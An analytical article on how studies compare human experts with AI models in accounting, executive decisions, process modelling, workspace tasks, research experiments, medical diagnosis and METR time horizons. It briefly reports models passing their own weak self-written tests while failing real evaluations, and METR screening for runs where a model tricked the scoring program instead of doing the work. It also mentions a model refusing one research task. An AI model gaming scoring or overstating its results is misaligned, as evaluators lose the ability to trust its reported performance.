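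Models have improved on the original tasks too. The top score in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, which now uses 100 tasks, is 71.5%. This is a large improvement on the earlier 56.4% if the old and new task sets are equally hard, but it is still well below the perfect scores on the simplified versions.

### What the accountants did without

The participants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company. Claude also lacked both, but a model normally starts a task that way. An accountant who has closed the same company's books for three years knows which supplier always invoices late and whom to call about an odd payment. Removing this knowledge makes the comparison simpler, but it also removes one of the main advantages of employing someone.

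Closing the books for a single month is also easier than closing them for a year. In 2025 the research group Penrose had models close the books of a real software company month after month and compared the balances with those of a certified accountant. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's balances after the first month, but moved further from them as the months went on. Newer models may do better, but Mercor's tasks can't show whether they do because each task covers only one closing.

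The tasks tested searching through files, attention to detail and following instructions closely, which are what models do best. Barton rightly warns that the results don't show that accountants are fully replaceable, because the tasks left out talking to clients and knowing what to ask. Barton still expects accounting to change substantially, even if models stop improving. That prediction is plausible, although the study didn't measure anyone's productivity in a real job.

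Mercor also has a commercial interest in how people interpret such results. It told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its business depends on AI companies wanting more expert-written tasks. Barton closes by arguing that tests should move on to work that was previously impossible or too expensive, which would require many more such tasks. This interest doesn't make the scores wrong, and Mercor volunteered several of the facts that weaken its headline, including the task writers' predictions.

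### Executives who wrote the questions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on business decisions that have no single correct answer. Forty-seven specialists in finance, marketing, business and product management wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. The specialists had passed a CV check and an interview. They were paid at local rates for early-career professionals, so the questions may be closer to executive level than the people who wrote them.

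A typical question is about 200 words long. In one, the head of a German grocery chain has to choose between opening 300 stores in northern Italy, entering a joint venture there, or investing mainly in Germany while trying out a few Italian stores. Each question's writer also listed five to ten points that a good answer should cover.

Six models answered every question from a single prompt, without tools or files. Two specialists graded each answer without knowing its source. They scored it from 1 to 5 on five general qualities, such as reasoning and clarity, marked it against the checklist, and ranked it among the other answers to the same question. Arnal and colleagues count a question as solved if the answer averages at least 3 on the general qualities and meets at least 60% of the checklist.

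For 33 of the 413 questions, the graders also saw an answer written by a person:

| | Solved, all 413 questions | Solved, same 33 questions | Checklist met (33) | General quality, 1 to 5 (33) | Ranked first (33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | – | 92.4% | 94.9% | 4.33 | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 39.4% | 54.8% | 4.04 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 33.3% | 51.0% | 3.80 | 6.1% |
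| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 21.2% | 46.6% | 3.62 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 24.2% | 45.3% | 3.50 | 4.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 12.1% | 37.8% | 3.16 | 1.5% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 13.6% | 36.9% | 3.05 | 1.5% |

The paper mainly compares the humans' 92.4% with the best model's 56.9%, but these percentages come from different sets of questions. On the 33 questions that both answered, the best model solved 39.4%, which widens the gap from 36 points to 53.

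The people who wrote the questions also wrote the human answers and the grading checklist, so they knew the criteria when they answered. Blind grading doesn't fix this, because it only keeps the grader from knowing who wrote each answer.

The table gives some idea of how much the human writers' inside knowledge of the checklist matters. People met 40 percentage points more of the checklist than Fable 5 did, but the difference in general quality, which graders scored from 1 to 5 without using the checklist, was only 0.29 points. Even Mistral Large, the weakest model, averaged above the required 3 for general quality, so most of the models' failures must come from the checklist.

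The grocery question requires a one-page memo that recommends one of the options. The checklist has eight points, including the political risk of cutting jobs, a breakdown of investment by type, and a comparison of labour costs with and without entering Italy. One model recommended investing mainly in Germany and gave financial reasons for rejecting the other options. The two graders gave it 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. An experienced manager who hadn't seen the checklist might also have left out several of these points, if only to keep the memo to one page.

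The process for writing the checklists made such omissions more likely. The question writers had to revise each question or checklist until a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the points, which took about 30 attempts on average. They could meet this limit by writing a question that needed better judgment, but also by adding a point that few people would guess they wanted.

The rankings are better evidence for the human specialists. Graders ranked the person's answer first 74% of the time, compared with the 14% expected by chance. Its average rank was 1.76 out of seven, so it beat about 87% of the competing model answers. The same graders also filled in the checklists, which may have influenced their rankings, and some of the six models are weak. But the checklists alone probably wouldn't produce such a strong preference. The specialists probably wrote better answers,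 but by a smaller margin than 92% against 39% suggests.

Graders often disagreed. Arnal and colleagues compared different graders' rankings of answers to the same question using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two people put the answers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. It was 0.34. If there are no ties, that means two graders agree on which of two answers is better about 67% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between GDPval's graders. For the German grocery memo, one grader's scores for general quality averaged 4.2 and the other's 1.8.

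Arnal and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4-Pro grade all the answers. Its rankings agreed with individual people's more closely than people's rankings agreed with each other, with tau between 0.47 and 0.51. They don't see this as a reason to trust it, because it gave the best models higher general scores than people did and the weakest models lower ones. That is a good reason not to use its scores unadjusted. A simpler explanation for its agreement with people, though, is that its rankings contain less random variation than one person's.

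A better human baseline would come from other specialists in the same field answering the questions without seeing the checklists. Repeating the test with newer models would also help, because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI has moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Analysts drawing business processes

Analysts often draw diagrams of how a company works, for example what happens between a customer's order and the delivery. Many use a standard set of symbols called Business Process Model and Notation, in which boxes represent tasks, diamonds represent decisions, and arrows show the order of events. In *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can turn a written description into such a diagram.

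This study, from January 2026, doesn't depend on the opinions of graders. Software calculates 39 measures, which fall into four groups:

- **Syntax:** whether the diagram follows the rules of the notation.
- **Ease of understanding:** whether features such as its size and complexity make it hard to read.
- **Meaning:** whether it represents the process in the description.
- **Validity:** whether the model has produced a correctly written file.

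Lauer and colleagues tested 17 open models on 105 descriptions. For the human baseline, five experts drew 45 diagrams. The experts scored higher on meaning and validity, while some models scored higher on form (syntax and ease of understanding). The differences were fairly small, unlike the wide gaps in the studies of accountants and executives.

How much each difference matters depends on what the diagram is for. A neat diagram that leaves out the credit check is worse than a messy one that includes it, so an average of the four groups could hide what an employer cares about most. The experts' lead on validity may matter less, because people usually draw these diagrams in an editor that writes the file for them, while the models had to write the file's code themselves. Giving a model an editor, or a program that checks the file and reports errors, might close much of that gap.

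The 17 models are also old. They came out between April 2024 and April 2025, and some are small enough to run on a laptop. The study is evidence that open models of that period were already close to experts on a narrow, well-described task. The best current models are much stronger than any of the 17, so the study can't settle whether people still have an advantage on meaning.

### When the people can use AI

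The accountants whose scores Mercor reported worked without AI. Some studies instead use an AI-assisted baseline, in which people can use AI while they do the task. What a comparison measures then depends on who has the AI:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Person alone and model alone | Which of them does better work without the other |
| Person with AI and person alone | How much AI helps the person |
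| Person with AI and model alone | How much the person adds to the AI |

*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds the digital workspaces of five employees at an internet company, including a logistics manager and a software developer. The workspaces contain 20,476 files, and the 388 tasks require the worker to find the relevant ones. A folder may contain several versions of the same document, and a report that uses an outdated version is wrong even if it reads well. The rubrics have about 19 criteria per task and cover both the final result and decisions along the way, such as which files the worker used.

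The best agent met about 60% of the criteria, and the average across combinations of models and scaffolds was 43.3%. The human baseline of 80.7% comes from 20 experts who were allowed to use agents. Tang and colleagues call it a "human+tool" result in their summary and describe it elsewhere as collaboration between humans and agents. A reader who sees only the 80.7% and 60% scores will probably assume that the humans worked alone.

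The published figures suggest that adding an expert to an agent raises the score by about 20 points, which is useful for an employer deciding whether to let agents work unsupervised. But they don't include a score for people working alone, which an employer needs when deciding whether to buy agents in the first place. People alone might have scored 50%, below both the agents and the combination, or 80%, in which case the agents added almost nothing.

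*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) has seven tasks that involve building AI agents for businesses, such as an agent that checks suppliers' invoices or one that handles airline bookings. The tasks are deliberately vague. A second model plays the customer, describes broadly what the business needs and gives details only when asked. The finished agent then has to work on new data.

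Two people did each task for the human baseline, and they could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 was also the best AI entry, scoring 59.1%. The comparison is therefore between Claude Code on its own and Claude Code directed by a person. It measures how much that direction adds, but can't show whether the person could have built the agent without help.

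The models' weaknesses suggest that an experienced person might help by asking the customer more questions and writing harder tests. Opus 5 uncovered only 65% of the requirements that the customer was holding back. Models were also bad at testing their own work. In 65% of the attempts where they wrote tests for their agents, they reached a nearly perfect score on those tests, although the agents did much worse on the real evaluation. When Claude Opus 4.8 revised its agents, their scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on its own tests but 3.2 on the real evaluation.

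The scoring makes it difficult to compare people and models fairly. Each model builds each agent three times, and Srivastava and colleagues use the lowest of the three results for each test item. If the results on one item are 40, 60 and 80, the lowest is 40, but the lowest of two chosen at random would average about 47. A baseline with one attempt from each of two people would therefore look better than a model of the same ability, because it has fewer chances of a low result. Collecting the same number of attempts from people and models, or comparing averages, would avoid this.

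The choice of AI tool could also make a big difference to an AI-assisted person's score. GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% in the scaffold that Srivastava and colleagues built and 33.3% in Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent, although Codex may have had a larger budget. A report on an AI-assisted baseline should therefore name the tool and the model behind it, as well as give the person's qualifications.

People working with an AI agent don't always do better than the agent alone. McCombs School of Business' *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* describes a study with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, in which early-career professionals used an AI agent on tasks that, according to KPMG, closely mirrored client work. About 50% of them did better than the agent did alone, 26% did about the same and 24% did worse.

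Some of this variation is probably chance. Even if the people contributed nothing, some results would be above the agent's usual score and some below it. Chance alone wouldn't normally put twice as many above as below, so the people probably helped on average. But chance might explain why the researchers couldn't predict from conventional measures of ability who would beat the agent. Having each person do several more tasks would show whether the same people keep beating it.

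Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study of accountants using AI in which senior staff gained more than junior staff. Senior staff stepped in when the system's confidence was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output. A baseline set by people using AI therefore depends on how well they notice its mistakes, which may be a different skill from doing the task themselves.

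Mercor originally wanted to study this too. Accountants average 37% alone, which leaves plenty of room to improve with AI, so Barton's explanation that Claude's perfect scores left no room to measure how much AI helps isn't quite right. But the tasks couldn't show a person improving on Claude's work, because an accountant using Claude could only match its perfect score or lower it by changing a correct answer.

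AI-assisted baselines also go out of date faster than other human baselines. An accountant working alone will probably perform about as well next year as this year, but an accountant with an agent will improve whenever the agent does. If a new model scored 82% on Workspace-Bench, it would beat the 20 experts who used older agents, but those experts might score 90% with the new model. To find out whether people still improve on what the agent does alone, Tang and colleagues would have to retest them with each new generation of agents.

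## AI researchers and physicians given the same tasks as models

AI did better than people in two studies from October 2026, one on choosing experiments in AI research and the other on diagnosing patients. In both, people and models had to decide at each step what to find out next, but the human baselines were very different. TasteVal, by Jaffe and Sherburn, compares models with the best of a few specialists, who typically worked for 67 hours on one task. Microsoft's study compares its diagnostic system with general physicians, who spent an average of 12 minutes on each case in an earlier version of the test.

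### What people and models do in TasteVal

TasteVal gets its name from "research taste", the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret results. It covers only experiments and their interpretation, because every participant receives a problem. The eight tasks include choosing training data, predicting human preferences and making models resist malicious prompts.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep these tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. The researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of messy web text in nine languages and picks 500 million to train a small language model. The score depends on how well that model predicts clean text in the nine languages, weighted equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how much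 Chinese text to throw away and how often to repeat the Zulu text.

People and models describe their experiments to the same coding agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, which runs them and reports the results. A researcher with good ideas is therefore not at a disadvantage for programming slowly. The agent isn't told whether a request came from a person or a model.

Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing time on a single GPU, the type of chip used to train AI, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Time spent thinking between experiments counts only towards the 120 hours. Twenty-four experts took part, with an average of three and at least two per task. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The 20 models made six attempts at each task.

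### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure skill by how little computing time a researcher needs:

compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach the same score

Suppose the best expert uses all 40 GPU hours to reach a final score, and a model first reaches that score after 20. The model's multiplier is 40 / 20, or 2x, meaning it could match the expert's result in half the time on the same machine.

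If the model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the best expert needed about 7% of the 40 hours, or a little under three hours, to reach o1's final score.

Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest multiplier, at 2.3x. The table also gives each model's final score, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's result:

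| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |

Of the three models above the experts in this table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The results for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are consistent with their being slightly worse than the experts.

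The figure for Opus 5.5 is partly indirect. Once a model passes the best expert's score, the multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that score, not on any further progress. To avoid this, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result into human units using models they can compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. The conversion rate varies up to ninefold between tasks, so they calculate it separately for each one.

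### Why the same runs give two rates of progress

A doubling every 3.0 months measured by computing time is compatible with one every 14.6 months measured by final score, because improvements on a research problem usually get smaller as work continues. A small lead in the final score can therefore represent a large saving in time.

Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 10 points to an expert's score, and the expert reaches 100 after 40 hours. A model that is always 10 points ahead scores 110 after 40 hours, which is only 10% higher than the expert's score. But the model reaches 100 after 20 hours, half the time the expert needs, so its compute multiplier is 2x.

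Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the final score rose 1.6-fold, from 0.70 to 1.14.

Whether progress appears to have sped up also depends on the measure. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The final scores show no statistically significant change in pace.

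The compute multiplier is more useful to a laboratory that is short of chips, since it shows how much more the laboratory could get from the chips it has. The final score matters more to someone who wants the best possible result and can wait for it. Neither directly measures how much faster AI research will go, because TasteVal runs one experiment at a time on one chip, while large laboratories run many experiments at once on far more hardware.

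### What each attempt cost

An attempt cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, about 32 times as much. Both figures include the GPU, which costs $100 for 40 hours. Most of the rest of the expert's cost is pay, at $119 an hour.

The difference in speed is much smaller, because an experiment takes the same time to run whether an expert or a model designed it. The median expert worked for 67 hours, and the median model attempt took 48 hours of wall-clock time.

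The cost comparison is more convincing in TasteVal than in GDPval or Mercor's accounting study, where someone would still have to check the model's work. In TasteVal, a program scores each result on data the researcher hasn't seen. Most research isn't scored this way, and the multipliers of two models roughly halved when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule.

Spending more on the models might also increase their lead. When a modified scaffold made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its computing efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost rose by 53%. The interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance.

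### How strong is the expert baseline?

The human baseline is the best expert attempt on each task, while a model's score is the average of its six attempts, which favours the humans. A randomly chosen expert would usually be slower than the baseline, so Opus 5.5's lead over a typical participant is probably larger than 2.3x.

On the other hand, a larger group would probably have set a higher standard. The 95% interval doesn't include this uncertainty, because Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and the models' attempts but kept the experts' results fixed. The interval's lower end is only 1.15, so a somewhat stronger group of experts could bring it below 1.

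The intervals are wide mainly because there are so few tasks. Opus 5.5 did only seven of the eight because it refused one, and a model's multiplier can be many times higher on one task than on another. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the tasks with a geometric mean. For two tasks, this is the square root of the product of their multipliers, so a model with 10x on one and 0.5x on the other would get about 2.2x. A research manager shouldn't expect the next project to go 2.3 times faster, because the model might be far better than a person on that project or clearly worse. Adding tasks would narrow the intervals much more than repeating the same ones.

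Some of the experts may also have struggled with the setup. A separate model checked each experiment's description before it reached the coding agent and could send it back. It sent descriptions back to experts an average of 5.6 times per attempt, mostly because they had left out details, compared with 0.5 times for Opus 5.5. Rejected descriptions used no computing time. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten GPU hours and the last ten, which suggests that they were still learning an unfamiliar way of working.

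The researchers might have benefited more than a model does from writing the code themselves. A researcher who normally reads the code and watches for odd behaviour can do less of that when a separate agent does the coding. Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it used the separate coding agent (0.84x) and when it wrote and ran its own code (0.80x), but that test didn't involve any people.

### What the experts did better

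The experts were more careful than Fable 5.1 to account for chance. If researchers train the same model twice with different random starting values, they get slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be due to chance. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure this variation and later ignored any single improvement that was smaller. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

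Experts also tended to change one thing at a time. They proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Opus 5.5, and cancelled 5.4 of them, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea halfway through. On tasks with quick and reliable scoring, the models kept their lead despite these habits. The habits would matter more in a project where one training run takes months and a false improvement leads everyone to pursue the wrong approach.

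The experts showed no advantage in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their ideas were. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of those combined known methods, 20% adjusted a standard recipe and 8% substantially changed a known method. Forty GPU hours on a set problem may be too little for either group to invent new methods.

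### How Microsoft tests diagnosis

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, also works in steps. It decides what to ask a patient, orders tests and revises its theories as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Earlier medical AI typically received all the information at once.

The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026, but *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. The researchers turned 304 difficult teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. Each simulation starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or make a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

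A language model with the full case file answers for the patient and the laboratory. It gives only the information requested and doesn't interpret it. If someone orders a test that isn't in the published case, the model invents a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians checked 508 of the model's replies. They flagged eight as possible problems but decided that none gave away the diagnosis.

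A language model grades each final diagnosis against the published one on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct because the treatment would be largely the same. When physicians checked 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the model's grading on five. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for diagnoses made by the AI and 0.87 for those made by physicians. This is much better agreement than GDPval's graders reached, probably because each diagnosis had a known answer.

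MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which one language model plays five doctors. For example, one keeps a list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading theory, and a third objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the scaffold, suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

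However, the scaffold reduces the cost of testing more than it reduces errors. Nori and colleagues found that o3 was right 78.6% of the time without it and 81.9% with it, while the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, Сизов (2026) similarly reports that stronger underlying models account for much of the improvement in the Science study, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best. A doctor using one of these models without the scaffold might therefore get much of the same accuracy.

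### From four times as accurate to twice

In King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft announced that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. By the time the Science study came out, the claim had fallen to "more than twice". The AI had hardly changed its score. The physicians had gained access to reference materials:

| | 2025 preprint | Science, 2026 |
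|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 80%, or 85.5% at its most expensive setting | 83% |
| Physicians without reference materials | 19.9% | 22% |
| Physicians with reference materials | – | 36% |

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the 2026 figures for the AI and for physicians with reference materials. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the 22% figure and specifies that the reference materials were textbooks and web search.

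The human baseline in the preprint came from 21 physicians in the US and UK, with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They made 764 diagnoses on the 56 newest cases, while the AI systems diagnosed all 304. The AI systems tended to score higher on those 56 cases than on the full set, so the mismatch didn't favor them.

Nori and colleagues had a good reason for banning internet searches, since physicians could have found the journal's cases and their answers online, and some search engines now add AI summaries. But physicians look things up at work, and with reference materials their score rose by 14 points, which closed almost a quarter of the 61-point gap. If any physicians found the published cases during their searches, the real benefit of looking things up is smaller.

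Effort may explain some of the remaining gap. The 21 physicians had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case, which is very little for illnesses that puzzled a hospital's doctors. But even the most accurate physician scored 41%, below the 49.3% that GPT-4o, a much older model than GPT-5.5, scored without the scaffold. Paying physicians for correct diagnoses, instead of asking them to complete as many cases as possible, would show whether more time helps.

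### Are hard cases a fair test?

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether MAI-DxO was finding exotic illnesses rather than recognising common ones. Nori and colleagues accept part of this objection. None of their patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they couldn't measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there.

False alarms matter more when a disease is rare. If two out of 1,000 patients have the disease, and a system wrongly suspects it in 5% of the others, about 50 people get unnecessary tests so that at most two can get the right diagnosis. A system could do very well on the journal's cases and still raise this many false alarms.

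The Science study partly answers the objection by adding more typical emergency cases. On these, Microsoft AI reports 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for physicians. MAI-DxO's lead shrinks from 47 points to 33 but is still large. The cases come from US emergency admissions, according to 박, so they may leave out people a hospital would examine and send home.

Oddly, MAI-DxO did no better on typical cases than on very hard ones. One possible reason is that a teaching case has a well-supported diagnosis and enough clues to reach it, while an ordinary hospital record may be incomplete or contain the wrong diagnosis. Some of the errors counted against the physicians and the AI could then be errors in the answer key, as with the emotion labels in HUME. Specialists could help settle this by reviewing the cases that MAI-DxO got wrong.

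A separate study of emergency diagnosis found a much smaller difference. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), an OpenAI model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The model received the patients' profiles and histories instead of having to ask for everything. Physicians may be at less of a disadvantage when they don't have to collect information through a chat window, but the two studies also used different cases and AI systems, so it's unclear from these results how much this matters.

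### Generalists and specialists

General physicians don't usually handle cases like the journal's alone. Сизов points out that specialists or teams would normally take them, and that the comparison included neither. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, raise the same objection to the preprint and add that Microsoft was testing its own product.

Nori and colleagues reply that they chose generalists because the cases span many areas of medicine. They argue that no single doctor could master them all, and that it's an open question whether to compare AI with one physician or with a whole hospital team. Dominic King, a vice president at Microsoft AI, told TechCrunch that the growing gap between the supply of medical expertise and the demand for it is the biggest problem in healthcare.

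A generalist is the right comparison for a patient in a remote clinic with no specialist nearby, but not for a large hospital, where the question is whether the system improves on the doctors who would take the case. TasteVal avoided this problem by matching each expert to a task in their own field.

Doing the same for diagnosis would be difficult because someone who knows the answer would have to pick the specialist, and sending a patient to a cancer specialist is already a strong hint. A better design would start each case with a generalist who can refer the patient or consult colleagues, and would count the extra time and cost. Microsoft tested its own product, but 박 reports that the company will give researchers its evaluation code, which would let others run the test with physicians they choose.

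### Simulated patients

Simulated patients answer every question clearly and in medical language, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand questions or hide what embarrasses them. In one case, a simulated patient who had drunk hand sanitizer admitted it as soon as MAI-DxO asked, but a real patient might have denied it. Physicians also lose more than the AI when a consultation is entirely in text, because they can't see how ill the patient looks or feel where it hurts.

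*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, warns that most studies comparing AI with physicians use simulated or neatly written cases, and that such results don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation ignores the risk and discomfort of tests and the wait for results. It therefore charges a system only the price of the procedure for ordering a biopsy to be certain, even though a patient might reasonably prefer to wait a week and see.

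Microsoft has begun a study with real patients in the emergency department and other parts of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To be more informative than the simulations, the study would have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the system, including outcomes for those who turn out to have nothing seriously wrong.

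## Human working time as the measure of programming tasks

In the studies of accountants, researchers and physicians, people and models competed on the same tasks. METR also gives both the same tasks, but it uses the people's working time to measure how hard each task is. If skilled programmers need two hours for one task and ten minutes for another, METR treats the two-hour task as harder. It then measures how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and summarises the result as the model's time horizon. A chart of these horizons against model release dates shows exponential growth. The New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

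### From timed people to a curve

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. The set METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, from quick jobs such as looking up a fact to projects of up to 30 hours.

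METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt most of the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. Each task usually gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, as TasteVal does with its multipliers, so one hour and four hours average to two hours.

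For the models, METR first chooses and adjusts a scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each test task. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and P is 1/2. Because the logarithms are to base 2, log2 h − log2 t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon.

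Suppose a model has h = 8 hours and b = 0.6. A one-hour task is three doublings shorter than the horizon, so P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.6 × 3)), or about 86%. Other lengths give:

| Human time | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% | 86% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The 80% horizon is the task length t at which P is 0.8. At that length, b(log2 h − log2 t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, so the task is 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than eight hours, or about 1.6 hours.

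This value of b is realistic. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a b of about 0.6.

An employer might want to know the 99% horizon instead, which would be about two and a half minutes in the example. METR doesn't report this figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to time reliably, and because a single broken task could change the result.

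### Common misreadings

Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that the model works for eight hours.

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do everything in a programmer's eight-hour day. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a horizon for programming is weak evidence of how well a model can do accounting.

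The 50% success rate is also easy to misread. According to METR, the model's performance is somewhere between having an even chance on every task of that length and always succeeding on half of them while always failing on the rest. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

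Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one model at one task, the attempts all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts were independent, the share would have been about 60%.

This matters to anyone who plans to let a model retry a task, as in one of the GDPval calculations. Suppose someone can recognise a correct result and gives the model three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 87.5% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% chance per attempt on the mixed third, at least one would succeed on only 62.5% of tasks.

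### Estimates from 2025 to November 2026

The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025), and those for the next three models come from tdo. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for the two Claude Opus models, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest estimate.

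| METR's estimate | Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

By February 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the models. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that month that most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for the model. The test had 19 tasks with human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, and failed only five every time. Cotra, who works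 at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the length at which Opus 4.6 fails half the time.

The interval around Opus 4.6's time horizon makes a large difference to the apparent speed of progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 came out about a year apart, so an increase from 59 minutes to 12 hours means the horizon doubled every 3.3 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was about 4.9 months, and if it was 66 hours, about two months. METR's trend is steadier than this two-model comparison because it uses many models, but the newest models have the least certain horizons. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

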